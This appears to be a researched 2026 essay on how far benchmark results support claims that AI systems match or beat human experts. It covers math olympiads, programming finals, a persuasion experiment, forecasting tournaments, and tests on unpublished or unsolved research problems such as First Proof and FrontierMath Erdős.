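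Dolinar confirmed the score, but he said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the IMO could not check how much computing the systems had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

Some people close to the contest also objected to the phrase "officially graded". A blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), called such claims "misrepresentations at best". Normally, the organisers fix a marking scheme before the exam, and markers called coordinators then go through the scripts with the leaders of each national team (vEnhance, *IMO 2024 and 2025*, 2025). Coordinators also discuss scripts among themselves to keep marks consistent, and *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* points out that the AI proofs were not checked in this way. Epoch AI nevertheless wrote in 2026 that the official judges had graded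 the AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. At most, this applies to Google's entry. The looser procedure probably made little difference to the score, since leaders and coordinators negotiate mostly over partial credit and the five AI proofs were complete.

The coordinator's post raises a more serious concern, which is that companies could withhold poor results. A student's marks are published even if they include a zero, but the 2025 contest had no formal rules for AI participation. The scores that companies announce may therefore overstate how well the systems they tried did overall.

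### Full marks in 2026

By July 2026, several AI systems had reportedly scored the maximum of 42. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 contestants did the same. It treats the AI results much alike, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) separates them by who graded them. Anthropic also published its own test.

| AI systems with 42 points | Who graded the proofs | Conditions |
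|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | The IMO's organisers, according to Xiaohongshu and Jurnalul | Problems supplied after the students' exam, a time limit, no human help |
| Claude Opus 5 | Three AI models, then human experts for one proof per problem | No tools, up to 256,000 tokens of output per attempt |
| Four models tested by the investor Deedy Das | AI agents based on Claude | Das's own test |

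Anthropic's test has the most detailed description. Opus 5 wrote four proofs for each problem, and the three AI models judged all 24 correct. Two of those judges were Anthropic's own models, so the human check matters. Anthropic had specified in advance that the experts would grade the first proof of each problem, so it could not pick the best of the four. The experts gave all of these proofs full marks. In one case the model ran out of tokens, and Anthropic reran it at a lower effort setting.

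Another test of the same problems gives a reason to be careful with informal grading. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's test but 35 in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a blog post by the software company Cline. Cline lists each model's best score, which should have raised the number. Stricter marking or bad luck could explain the difference.

The minimum score for "gold-medal level" also fell between the two years, from 35 points to 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). One British student won gold with exactly 29, from four complete solutions and one extra point. In Cline's test, the small model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 for about 12 cents, with three complete solutions and partial credit on the other three problems. Both scores are impressive, but neither required solving the hardest problems.

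A score of 42, the maximum, is a much stronger result than a gold medal because it supports the claim that a system matched the best contestants. It can't show that the system was better than them, because seven students also scored 42.

### What six olympiad problems can show

The contest has only six problems, so the result depends heavily on which ones the organisers choose. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies mainly on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rates an easy problem at about 5 and the hardest at 50. The five problems that Google's and OpenAI's systems solved in 2025 were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they missed was rated 50. The contest therefore showed only that the systems' limit lay somewhere between 25 and 50. Google's specialised AlphaProof system had already solved a problem rated 40 the year before.

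In the missed problem, the solver places rectangular tiles without overlaps on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares, leaving exactly one uncovered square in every row and column. The goal is to find the smallest possible number of tiles. The answer is 2,112, far below the natural guess of 4,048. Finding an arrangement with 2,112 tiles is hard, and proving that no arrangement uses fewer is harder. At least five students did both, since five had full marks.

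The problem people found easiest, about lines drawn through a triangular pattern of points, gave the AI systems more trouble than one might expect. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The AI systems took paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion. They received the same score that a one-sentence argument would, so marks alone don't show whether a system reasons as a person would.

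The usual calculation also gives a wide margin of error. The 95% Wilson interval is 44% to 97% for five problems out of six, and 61% to 100% for six out of six. Opus 5's 24 correct proofs barely narrow the interval, because they are four attempts at each of the same six problems.

The 2025 result did show progress in reliability. Earlier that year, *MathArena* had found that leading models outscored the top 1% of human participants in contests that ask only for an answer. On the AIME, o4-mini scored 91.7% and the top 1% of students scored 84.4%. But no model reached 25% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. Four months later, the two companies' systems each submitted five proofs without a logical gap, with only one submission per problem.

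These comparisons provide little evidence about research ability. The mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out, in a comment quoted by Willison, that IMO contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. Contestants also know that a clever school student could solve each problem, while researchers often don't know whether the statement they are trying to prove is true.

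### The 2025 programming finals

The ICPC World Finals is the leading programming contest for university students. In September 2025, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best student team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11. OpenAI reported that its system solved all 12, and Google's solved ten. Both AI systems solved the one problem that no student team solved.

Many of the rules were the same for OpenAI's system and the student teams. According to OpenAI, its system received the same problem statements, had the same five hours, and submitted its programs to the contest's own judge. It solved 11 problems on the first attempt at each and the hardest on the ninth. Student teams can also resubmit, with a 20-minute penalty for each wrong attempt at a problem they eventually solve. Eight wrong attempts would have added 160 minutes to OpenAI's total time, but time only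 breaks ties between teams that solve the same number of problems.

The main differences were in equipment. Each student team had three people and one computer, so only one person could type at a time. OpenAI used several models, including GPT-5 and an unreleased one that solved the last problem, and did not disclose how much computing power the models used. A contest organiser cannot easily equalise the equipment, because limiting both sides to the same hardware would handicap the AI system, much as a rule against sharing ideas would handicap a team.

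The result supports the claim that OpenAI's system outperforms the average specialist, if finalists count as specialists. The evidence that it outperforms the best specialists is weaker, since a one-problem lead over the winning team is no more significant than a single coin toss. On the hardest problem, the system did better than all 139 teams combined, but only within the five-hour limit, since the people who set the problem already had a solution.

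The contest also excludes professionals. Two months earlier, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won a contest in Tokyo on a single ten-hour optimisation problem, with an OpenAI system in second place.

### Persuading strangers in a text chat

Persuasion has no correct answers to score against, so a test has to measure changes in the people each side tries to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured these changes in 6,923 people across four experiments and 18,978 conversations.

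In the first three experiments, people recruited online rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for the statement, and rated the statement again. The software assigned partners at random, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI systems moved it.

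| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and prizes of up to £1,000 gave them a reason to try. AI led them by 3.1 to 6.1 points (95% interval). In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which was not statistically significant.

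The two sides had the same task, but AI could write much faster. It sent an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The software also prevented people from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested AI at roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

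Whether the slowed-down test is fairer depends on the claim. An organisation that uses AI to persuade people by text has no reason to slow it down, so AI's lead at full speed is the relevant figure for practical purposes. But the experiment gives no evidence that AI argues better than a coached debater when both write the same amount. Across the groups, the persuasive effect closely followed the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they were accurate, so being more persuasive does not necessarily mean informing people better.

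These results support the claim that AI outperforms the best specialists at one narrow task, changing strangers' opinions in a short text chat. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI. Each debater had only about 20 conversations in the first experiment, so an unusually good individual could have gone undetected. The study also did not test politicians, experienced salespeople, face-to-face conversation, or persuasion between people who know each other.

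The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group. Claude increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much, though the stakes were small.

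The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The charity conversations no longer had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### Forecasting tournaments

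The answers to forecasting questions cannot leak, because the events have not happened yet. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters still outperformed AI systems and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

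Metaculus tournaments compare each forecast with those of the other entrants. An entrant's peer score on a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, minus the average of the same quantity for everyone else. If one entrant gave 80% to an event that happened and all the others gave 60%, that entrant gets 100 × ln(0.8 / 0.6), or about 29 points. An entrant's rank depends on their total points across questions, and a skipped question earns nothing. These rules are the same for everyone, but they favor entrants who can research every question and keep every forecast up to date, which AI systems can do far more easily than people with other jobs.

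The field had hundreds of entrants, so the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Luck is a weaker explanation for AI systems taking three of the top five places, but how much weaker depends on their share of the field. If all entrants were equally good, AI systems would take at least three of the top five places less than 1% of the time if they made up a tenth of the field, and half the time if they made up half of it. AI systems may also make similar forecasts, in which case they would tend to do well or badly together.

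*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches. This is a notable concession, since Preseen came third in the spring cup. The essay also mentions that top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so a person's ranking may partly reflect an AI system's work.

A separate analysis, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, is better suited to comparing AI systems with the best specialists. The institute reported that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on its ForecastBench test. Parity here means that the institute could not detect a difference between them.

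Together, these results support the claim that the leading AI forecasters outperform typical entrants and roughly match the best specialists, but one first place is not enough to show that they outperform those specialists. The claim also covers only ordinary questions about whether something will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers at the institute thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions, which often matter most for decisions.

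## Testing on unpublished and unsolved research problems

A test can use results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, or problems that nobody has solved. Both can protect against leaked answers as well as forecasting does.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI listed the familiar features of older tests, and each approach gives up one of them. First Proof is not easy to grade, because its answers are full proofs that experts have to read. Epoch AI's two collections of unsolved problems give up the assumption that human experts will do better than AI systems. Burnham noted that such problems can still be easy to grade, since a computer can check some solutions that no person knows how to find. He also suggested using the methods people already use to judge one another's work, as First Proof does by having answers refereed the way mathematics journals referee papers.

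### First Proof's informal first batch

In February 2026, First Proof posted ten lemmas online, which are smaller results on the way to a larger theorem. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* explains that leading mathematicians had solved them but not yet published the answers. Anyone could try them for a week, with any system. The organisers set no firm rules and graded nothing, and the counts that followed varied widely:

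| Systems | Solved, out of 10 | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2 | First Proof's organisers |
| An unreleased OpenAI model | 5, later 6 | OpenAI, with advice from experts |
| All systems combined | "maybe eight" | The mathematician Daniel Litt |

The top two rows come from The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, which also reports that mathematicians had found possible holes in at least one of OpenAI's six proofs. Litt gave his estimate in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, and said the systems had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

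In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI disclosed that for some problems it had used human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts, so its six is not a pass@1 score. It had also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. A mathematician in the right field could make the same selection, but most other users could not.

### One attempt, no human help

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure. Each problem's author had to supply a complete proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online, and to state in advance how novel and difficult it was. Authors agreed to discuss the problem with an AI system only if the provider kept no data, and not to work for AI companies between March and September. Another expert then refereed each human proof.

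The organisers tried their candidate problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of the models solved any of the final ten problems. The organisers dropped two other candidates because an AI response or search quickly led to a known result. This screening probably made the test a little harder for AI systems than a random selection of unpublished lemmas.

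First Proof ran all the tests itself, which ruled out human help during the tests. It tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, along with three harnesses from academic teams, including ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. Each system had one attempt at each problem, 24 hours for all ten, and no limit on tokens. Companies could not enter unreleased models.

### What the referees counted as solved

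Thirty referees met at Harvard in June to grade 39 solutions. (A technical fault had left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem.) Random animal names hid which system had written each solution, and at least two referees graded each one. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. An error was minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without further review.

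Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credited ProofCouncil with six or seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five, giving ranges because some answers were borderline. First Proof's later comparison implies seven for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

Some of the disagreements did not affect the outcome. One referee found ProofCouncil's answer to the first problem essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions for unclear wording, but the answer passed under either judgment. The third problem shows how much judgment it can take to decide whether a problem has been solved. In it, a set of weights adds up to 1, and each weight has a coin that lands heads with probability p. The total is the sum of the weights whose coins land heads. The problem is to find the values of p for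 which the total is at least p with probability at least p. With two equal weights and p = 0.6, the total reaches 0.6 only if both coins land heads, which happens 36% of the time, less than the required 60%.

ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, for every positive whole number k, and for a further family, p = 2/k, that appears to be new. But it missed a connection to an older conjecture, which the problem's authors had used to prove the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Neither ProofCouncil nor the authors settled every value below 1/3. All three referees asked for minor revisions, and the answer passed, though it would have failed if passing had required proving the authors' theorem.

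The referees also had instructions to pass any comprehensible, correct proof, however bad its citations. This affected the second problem, a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands. Richard Schwartz had proved the conjecture in an earlier paper, and three systems solved the variant by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil reused his terminology and even his labels without citing him, which the referees thought would probably mean immediate rejection at a journal. One referee found it "pretty shocking" that another system's list of references left out the referee's own work. An answer with a passing grade therefore has mathematics that is right or easy to repair, but it may not be ready to publish.

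The referees found that the AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest ones too briefly. Finding an error in a step covered this way takes an expert, so repeating tests like this for each new model would require a lot of expert time.

### Nine out of ten in October

The third batch, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the systems and their base models. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces the official scores and tests another system on the same problems.

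| System | Main base model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (from Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as correct, and giving no answer scored 0. If a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. All of Humanize's submissions contained major errors. The count of correct answers doesn't distinguish declining from failing, but a wrong proof wastes the time of whoever checks it.

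First Proof (2026) reported costs of $36 for Astra and $1,888 for ProofCouncil, so ProofCouncil's two extra solutions cost about $926 each. More spending did not guarantee a better result. The Humanize run cost about $2,000, and in June ProofCouncil's attempt at a geometry problem cost $951, though no system made substantial progress on that problem. MerLean did worse than Astra alone even though Astra was one of its base models.

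With only ten problems, chance could account for some of these gaps. ProofCouncil's nine correct answers give it a 95% Wilson interval of 60% to 98%, and Astra's seven give it an interval of 40% to 89%. Even if ProofCouncil solved every problem that Astra did, the two systems would differ on only two problems, too few for a statistically significant difference. First Proof noted that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, but the June problems were different, so part of the improvement may reflect an easier batch.

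Citations had improved since June, but the referees judged them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

### Did the humans win?

After the June results, Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* reported that no model had matched a top human mathematician. Nature wrote that the models had fallen short of top mathematicians' problem-solving skills.

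But no mathematician took the test. First Proof accepted a problem only if its author had already solved it, so the human score was ten out of ten before the test began. Ten different authors or teams produced that score, each working on a problem of their own choosing with no deadline. As on Tier 4, an AI system could at best equal it. If the contributors had swapped problems and worked for 24 hours, most would presumably have solved very few. ProofCouncil may well have outperformed every individual mathematician on the October batch, but nobody has tested either claim.

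The authors' statements about difficulty come closest to a human baseline. Larry Guth estimated that he spent about two weeks, at a third of his working time, on his geometry problem, which every AI system failed to solve. A problem about random processes took three mathematicians four to five weeks, but one AI system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. So the time people needed was a poor guide to which problems AI systems could solve.

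These times also depend on what the solver has read. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to solve the Möbius problem fairly quickly, but thought that someone who didn't know it might need years. The AI systems followed his earlier proof, so that graduate student is the right comparison for them.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Using unsolved problems reverses the selection, because the human score starts at zero. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems one attempt at each of 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A system could succeed by either proving or disproving the conjecture.

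Bloom had earlier criticised the use of his catalogue of Erdős problems as a benchmark. Many of the problems that AI systems had solved were obscure, and the solutions were simple variations on well-known techniques. For the new test, he chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if it came from a person. The choice is subjective and reflects his own interests. The 68 conjectures come from only 65 problems. One of these is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number, and a proof of one would settle all three.

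The systems worked without internet access but had a Lean installation, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program checked that each submission's theorem statement exactly matched the trusted version and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, then replayed the whole proof from scratch. Therefore, a system could not pass by proving a similar but easier theorem or by assuming the result.

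GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's success rate was 3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 1% to 10%. Its lead of two problems to none over each of the other models would not be significant by the paired test. However, Astra solved both problems again every time Epoch AI repeated them, so its successes were not luck.

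The score also depends on which prices are used. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time of the test, so the software calculated costs at the lower rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, and attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because its true cost, $405, exceeded $300. With the budget Astra actually had, the score would have been three out of 68, or 4%.

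### Solved every time, or once in three attempts

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, which brought the total number of solved problems to five. These attempts do not count toward the benchmark score.

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
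| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The success rates are rough because budgets and settings varied, but they show that Astra could reliably solve problems 74 and 126. An evaluator who tried problem 548 or 571 only once, however, would probably have recorded a failure.

Failures on the other problems are also weak evidence that Astra can't solve any particular one. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, two to five on each, and none succeeded. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Astra may well be able to solve a few of the 56.

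All the attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI estimated that the benchmark run itself cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of its two solutions.

Problem 1, the oldest of the five, dates from 1931, and Erdős later called it perhaps his first serious problem. The task is to find n whole numbers, all at most N, such that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 4, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best human construction had brought N down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that constructions exist with N below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

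Problem 126 concerns how many primes divide at least one of the sums formed by adding any n whole numbers in pairs. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this count grows at least as fast as log n. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n, a far stronger result. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that Astra's four proofs contained three distinct arguments, so it was not just repeating one lucky idea.

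They considered the proof of problem 548, a 1962 conjecture about trees inside networks, surprisingly short and elegant. The proof of problem 571 seemed the most difficult of the five, and its relation to earlier work was still unclear. Lean makes it very likely that all five results are correct, but mathematicians still need time to work out how much of the work is new.

### The extra work of a Lean proof

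A system that finds a correct argument can still fail FrontierMath Erdős, because it also has to write the argument in Lean. An ordinary paper can cite a known theorem in one line, but if Lean's library does not contain that theorem, the system has to prove it from more basic results.

The unit distance conjecture is an extreme case. It concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square, for example, give four such pairs. Erdős expected the largest possible number to grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. Adamczewski and Bloom count the result among a few that mark a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematics, because the problem was famous and many papers had been written about it.

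The disproof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument depended on a deep result that was missing from the library. A model with the same idea would probably have run out of money on FrontierMath Erdős and scored zero. Astra's 3% score on the benchmark could therefore considerably understate the share of the problems it can solve on paper.

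Lean also checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, and an error in that statement could make the problem much easier than the one Erdős posed. Fifty of the 68 statements came from Google DeepMind's library, and AI systems wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch AI acknowledged that errors might remain and was looking for more expert reviewers.

### Problems whose solutions a program can test

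FrontierMath: Open Problems avoids Lean by asking for an object that is hard to find but that a program can test, such as a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm. An AI system first solved one of these problems in March 2026. The collection held 50 problems in August, according to Adamczewski and Bloom.

Writing a program to check solutions to each unsolved problem has several weaknesses. Most open questions do not fit this format because they ask for a proof of a general statement. Some of the programs accept strong numerical evidence that falls short of a proof. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, which would limit the highest possible score to between 60% and 90%. In FrontierMath Erdős, by contrast, a system can still score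 on a false conjecture by disproving it.

### The failures that nobody announces

FrontierMath Erdős shows how misleading reporting only successes would be. Astra's two solutions in the benchmark run cost $218 and $247. If Epoch AI had published only those, readers would have concluded that an important open problem costs about $230 to solve. Counting the 66 failures raises the cost per solution to about $10,000.

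In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, Terence Tao complained that "Successes are announced and failures are not." He added that companies often don't disclose what the work cost or how much mathematicians guided it, and that part of a solution may already exist in the literature. After OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success. He also wanted to see its prompts.

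Even a count of successes can be wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it had only found solutions that other people had already published. A catalogue may list a problem as "open" only because its editor does not know of a solution.

One remedy is to choose the problems before knowing the results. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics preprints, one per paper. They gave each to GPT-5.6 Sol and passed the unresolved ones to two stronger models in turn. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, covering 62.5% of the sample. The median first attempt cost about a dollar.

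That figure is far above 3% but much less certain. Another copy of the same model checked each answer and accepted 84% of them, and no experts verified the mathematics. Some counterexamples relied on careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture about graphs with a single-point graph, a case its proposers probably never meant to include. About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes used objects that a specialist would routinely try. Many of these conjectures had also been public for only a few months, so they had received much less attention than a famous Erdős problem.

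OpenAI's October 2026 release falls between a selective announcement and a controlled test. The company disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. Many of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Few of the manuscripts can have completed peer review by December, since refereeing a typical proof takes six months or more, according to Scientific American.

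Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician must still check that the formal statement matches the open problem. For example, *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a benchmark of 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, describes OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result as a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions can break down in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. This does not imply that they can break down without such a force.

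### Better than everyone who has tried

An AI system that solves an open problem without human help is superhuman in the sense that it has outperformed everyone who has tried that problem, however many others it misses. Nobody had solved any of the 68 Erdős conjectures, so Astra's 66 failures match the human record and don't detract from its two successes. A mathematician who solved two of Bloom's problems in a week would be celebrated, and nobody would fault them for not solving the other 66.

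The claim is especially strong for problem 1, which was well known and had been open since 1931. But Astra solved it only in attempts that cost more than $300, so the benchmark's 3% figure leaves out what may be Astra's most impressive result.

The low solve rate also reflects when Bloom chose the problems. He roughly estimated that AI systems had already solved three to five Erdős problems of similar importance by August 2026, and these could not appear on his list because they were no longer open. If he had chosen a year earlier, the list might have included some of them, and Astra might have scored higher.

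A low solve rate does count against the broader claim that AI systems are better than mathematicians at solving open problems. But neither kind of test can settle whether they are, because First Proof uses problems that people have solved and FrontierMath Erdős uses problems that people have tried and failed to solve. A fair comparison would start with newly posed conjectures that neither side had worked on, and count how many each solved in the same period.

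These tests cover only one part of research, because in all of them a person had already written the statement to be proved. Abouzaid and colleagues consider interesting conjectures and useful definitions at least as important as proofs, but they have no concrete proposal yet for testing whether AI systems can produce them. Litt, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

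## Wording a claim that the evidence supports

A final-answer test measures how often a system reaches the right answer. Most claims are about the system's mathematical ability, which is broader. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasts short-answer mathematics with research problems that need an end-to-end argument, which is hard to verify without expert review.

### What a right answer shows

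When straight lines join every pair of n points on a circle, and no three lines cross at the same point inside, they divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5. A solver who assumes that the number keeps doubling would answer 524,288 for n = 20. A solver who fits a fourth-degree polynomial to the same five counts would answer 5,036, which is correct. Neither has proved anything, but the second would get the point on a test that grades only final answers.

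A blind guess would almost never hit 5,036, so the problem is "guess-proof" in the usual sense, but an educated guess could still succeed. Such guesses were fairly common when mathematicians looked closely at one model's work. In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked 14 mathematicians to analyse 29 unedited records, supplied by OpenAI, of o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath problems. The model got 13 answers right. The reviewers thought it had solved more than half of those problems entirely as intended. It had "cheesed" the others to some extent, meaning that it reached the answer without all the intended reasoning. In one case, it formed a correct conjecture by informal reasoning and used it without trying to prove it.

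About 75% of the records also contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. Even if all 16 failed attempts contained hallucinations, at least five or six of the 13 correct ones did too. These proportions may not hold for the whole benchmark. The model got 45% of this sample right, compared with the 32% that OpenAI announced, so the sample was probably easier than average.

By January 2026, problem authors were commenting on newer models' solutions. Epoch AI reported that Jay Pantone found the solutions to two of his Tier 4 problems valid, but both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Ken Ono generally approved of a solution to his problem, though he thought the written explanation lacked some rigour. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved Joel Hass's problem, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. More authors could usefully test models on a changed version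 of their problem, because a lucky guess would rarely be right for both versions.

Shortcuts can also lose points. One problem was still unsolved at the time, and its author thought models got it wrong because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had needed to prove it in his own research, where the truth turned out to be more subtle. A solver who assumes that the regions keep doubling would fail a problem like this. Not every problem penalizes such guesses, because contributors differed in how much attention they gave to preventing guessing. One treated it as a critical constraint, while Daniel Litt has written that he did not fully take in the requirement.

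Pantone remarked that Astra's solution to the last unsolved Tier 4 problem was close to his own, which suggests that shortcuts may be getting less common, but this is only one problem out of 41. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey of reasoning records for the models that now lead the tier, so it isn't known how many of Astra's right answers came with a sound argument.

### How far a FrontierMath score carries

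In early 2025, a former olympiad medallist argued that even mathematically trained outsiders could learn very little from a FrontierMath score. In his experience, o3-mini could not solve recent olympiad problems and did worse on school proof contests than he had in ninth grade. One problem it kept getting wrong was whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive whole numbers so that it lands on each number exactly once and makes a jump of each positive whole-number length exactly once.

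The answer is yes. To reach the smallest number not yet visited, the grasshopper first jumps to a number far beyond any used so far and then jumps back, which makes both lengths new. To use the smallest length not yet used, it jumps far out again and then jumps forward by that length. Alternating between the two eventually covers every number and every length. Four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader in Hungary solved this. If only the final answer were graded, the problem would be almost useless as a test, because a coin toss gives the right answer half the time and all the difficulty lies in the construction.

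The critic suspected that many FrontierMath problems needed a standard idea and careful calculation, as short-answer contest problems often do. He noted that o3-mini had scored 28% on the hardest of the three tiers, close to its overall score, so the tiers did not seem to match what the model found difficult. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI replied that the high-scoring run had used much longer reasoning than the public product allowed, and that the model had used the extra reasoning to catch its own mistakes. The critic accepted this as an important correction but still wanted results on problems he could see.

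Later events partly support both Glazer and the critic. Glazer had expected o3 to win olympiad gold easily because it scored 25% on FrontierMath. The critic was right that this was too much to infer, because the score was a poor guide to what the model could prove. But the score was a fairly good early sign of where the field was heading, since other systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal level within seven months of that result.

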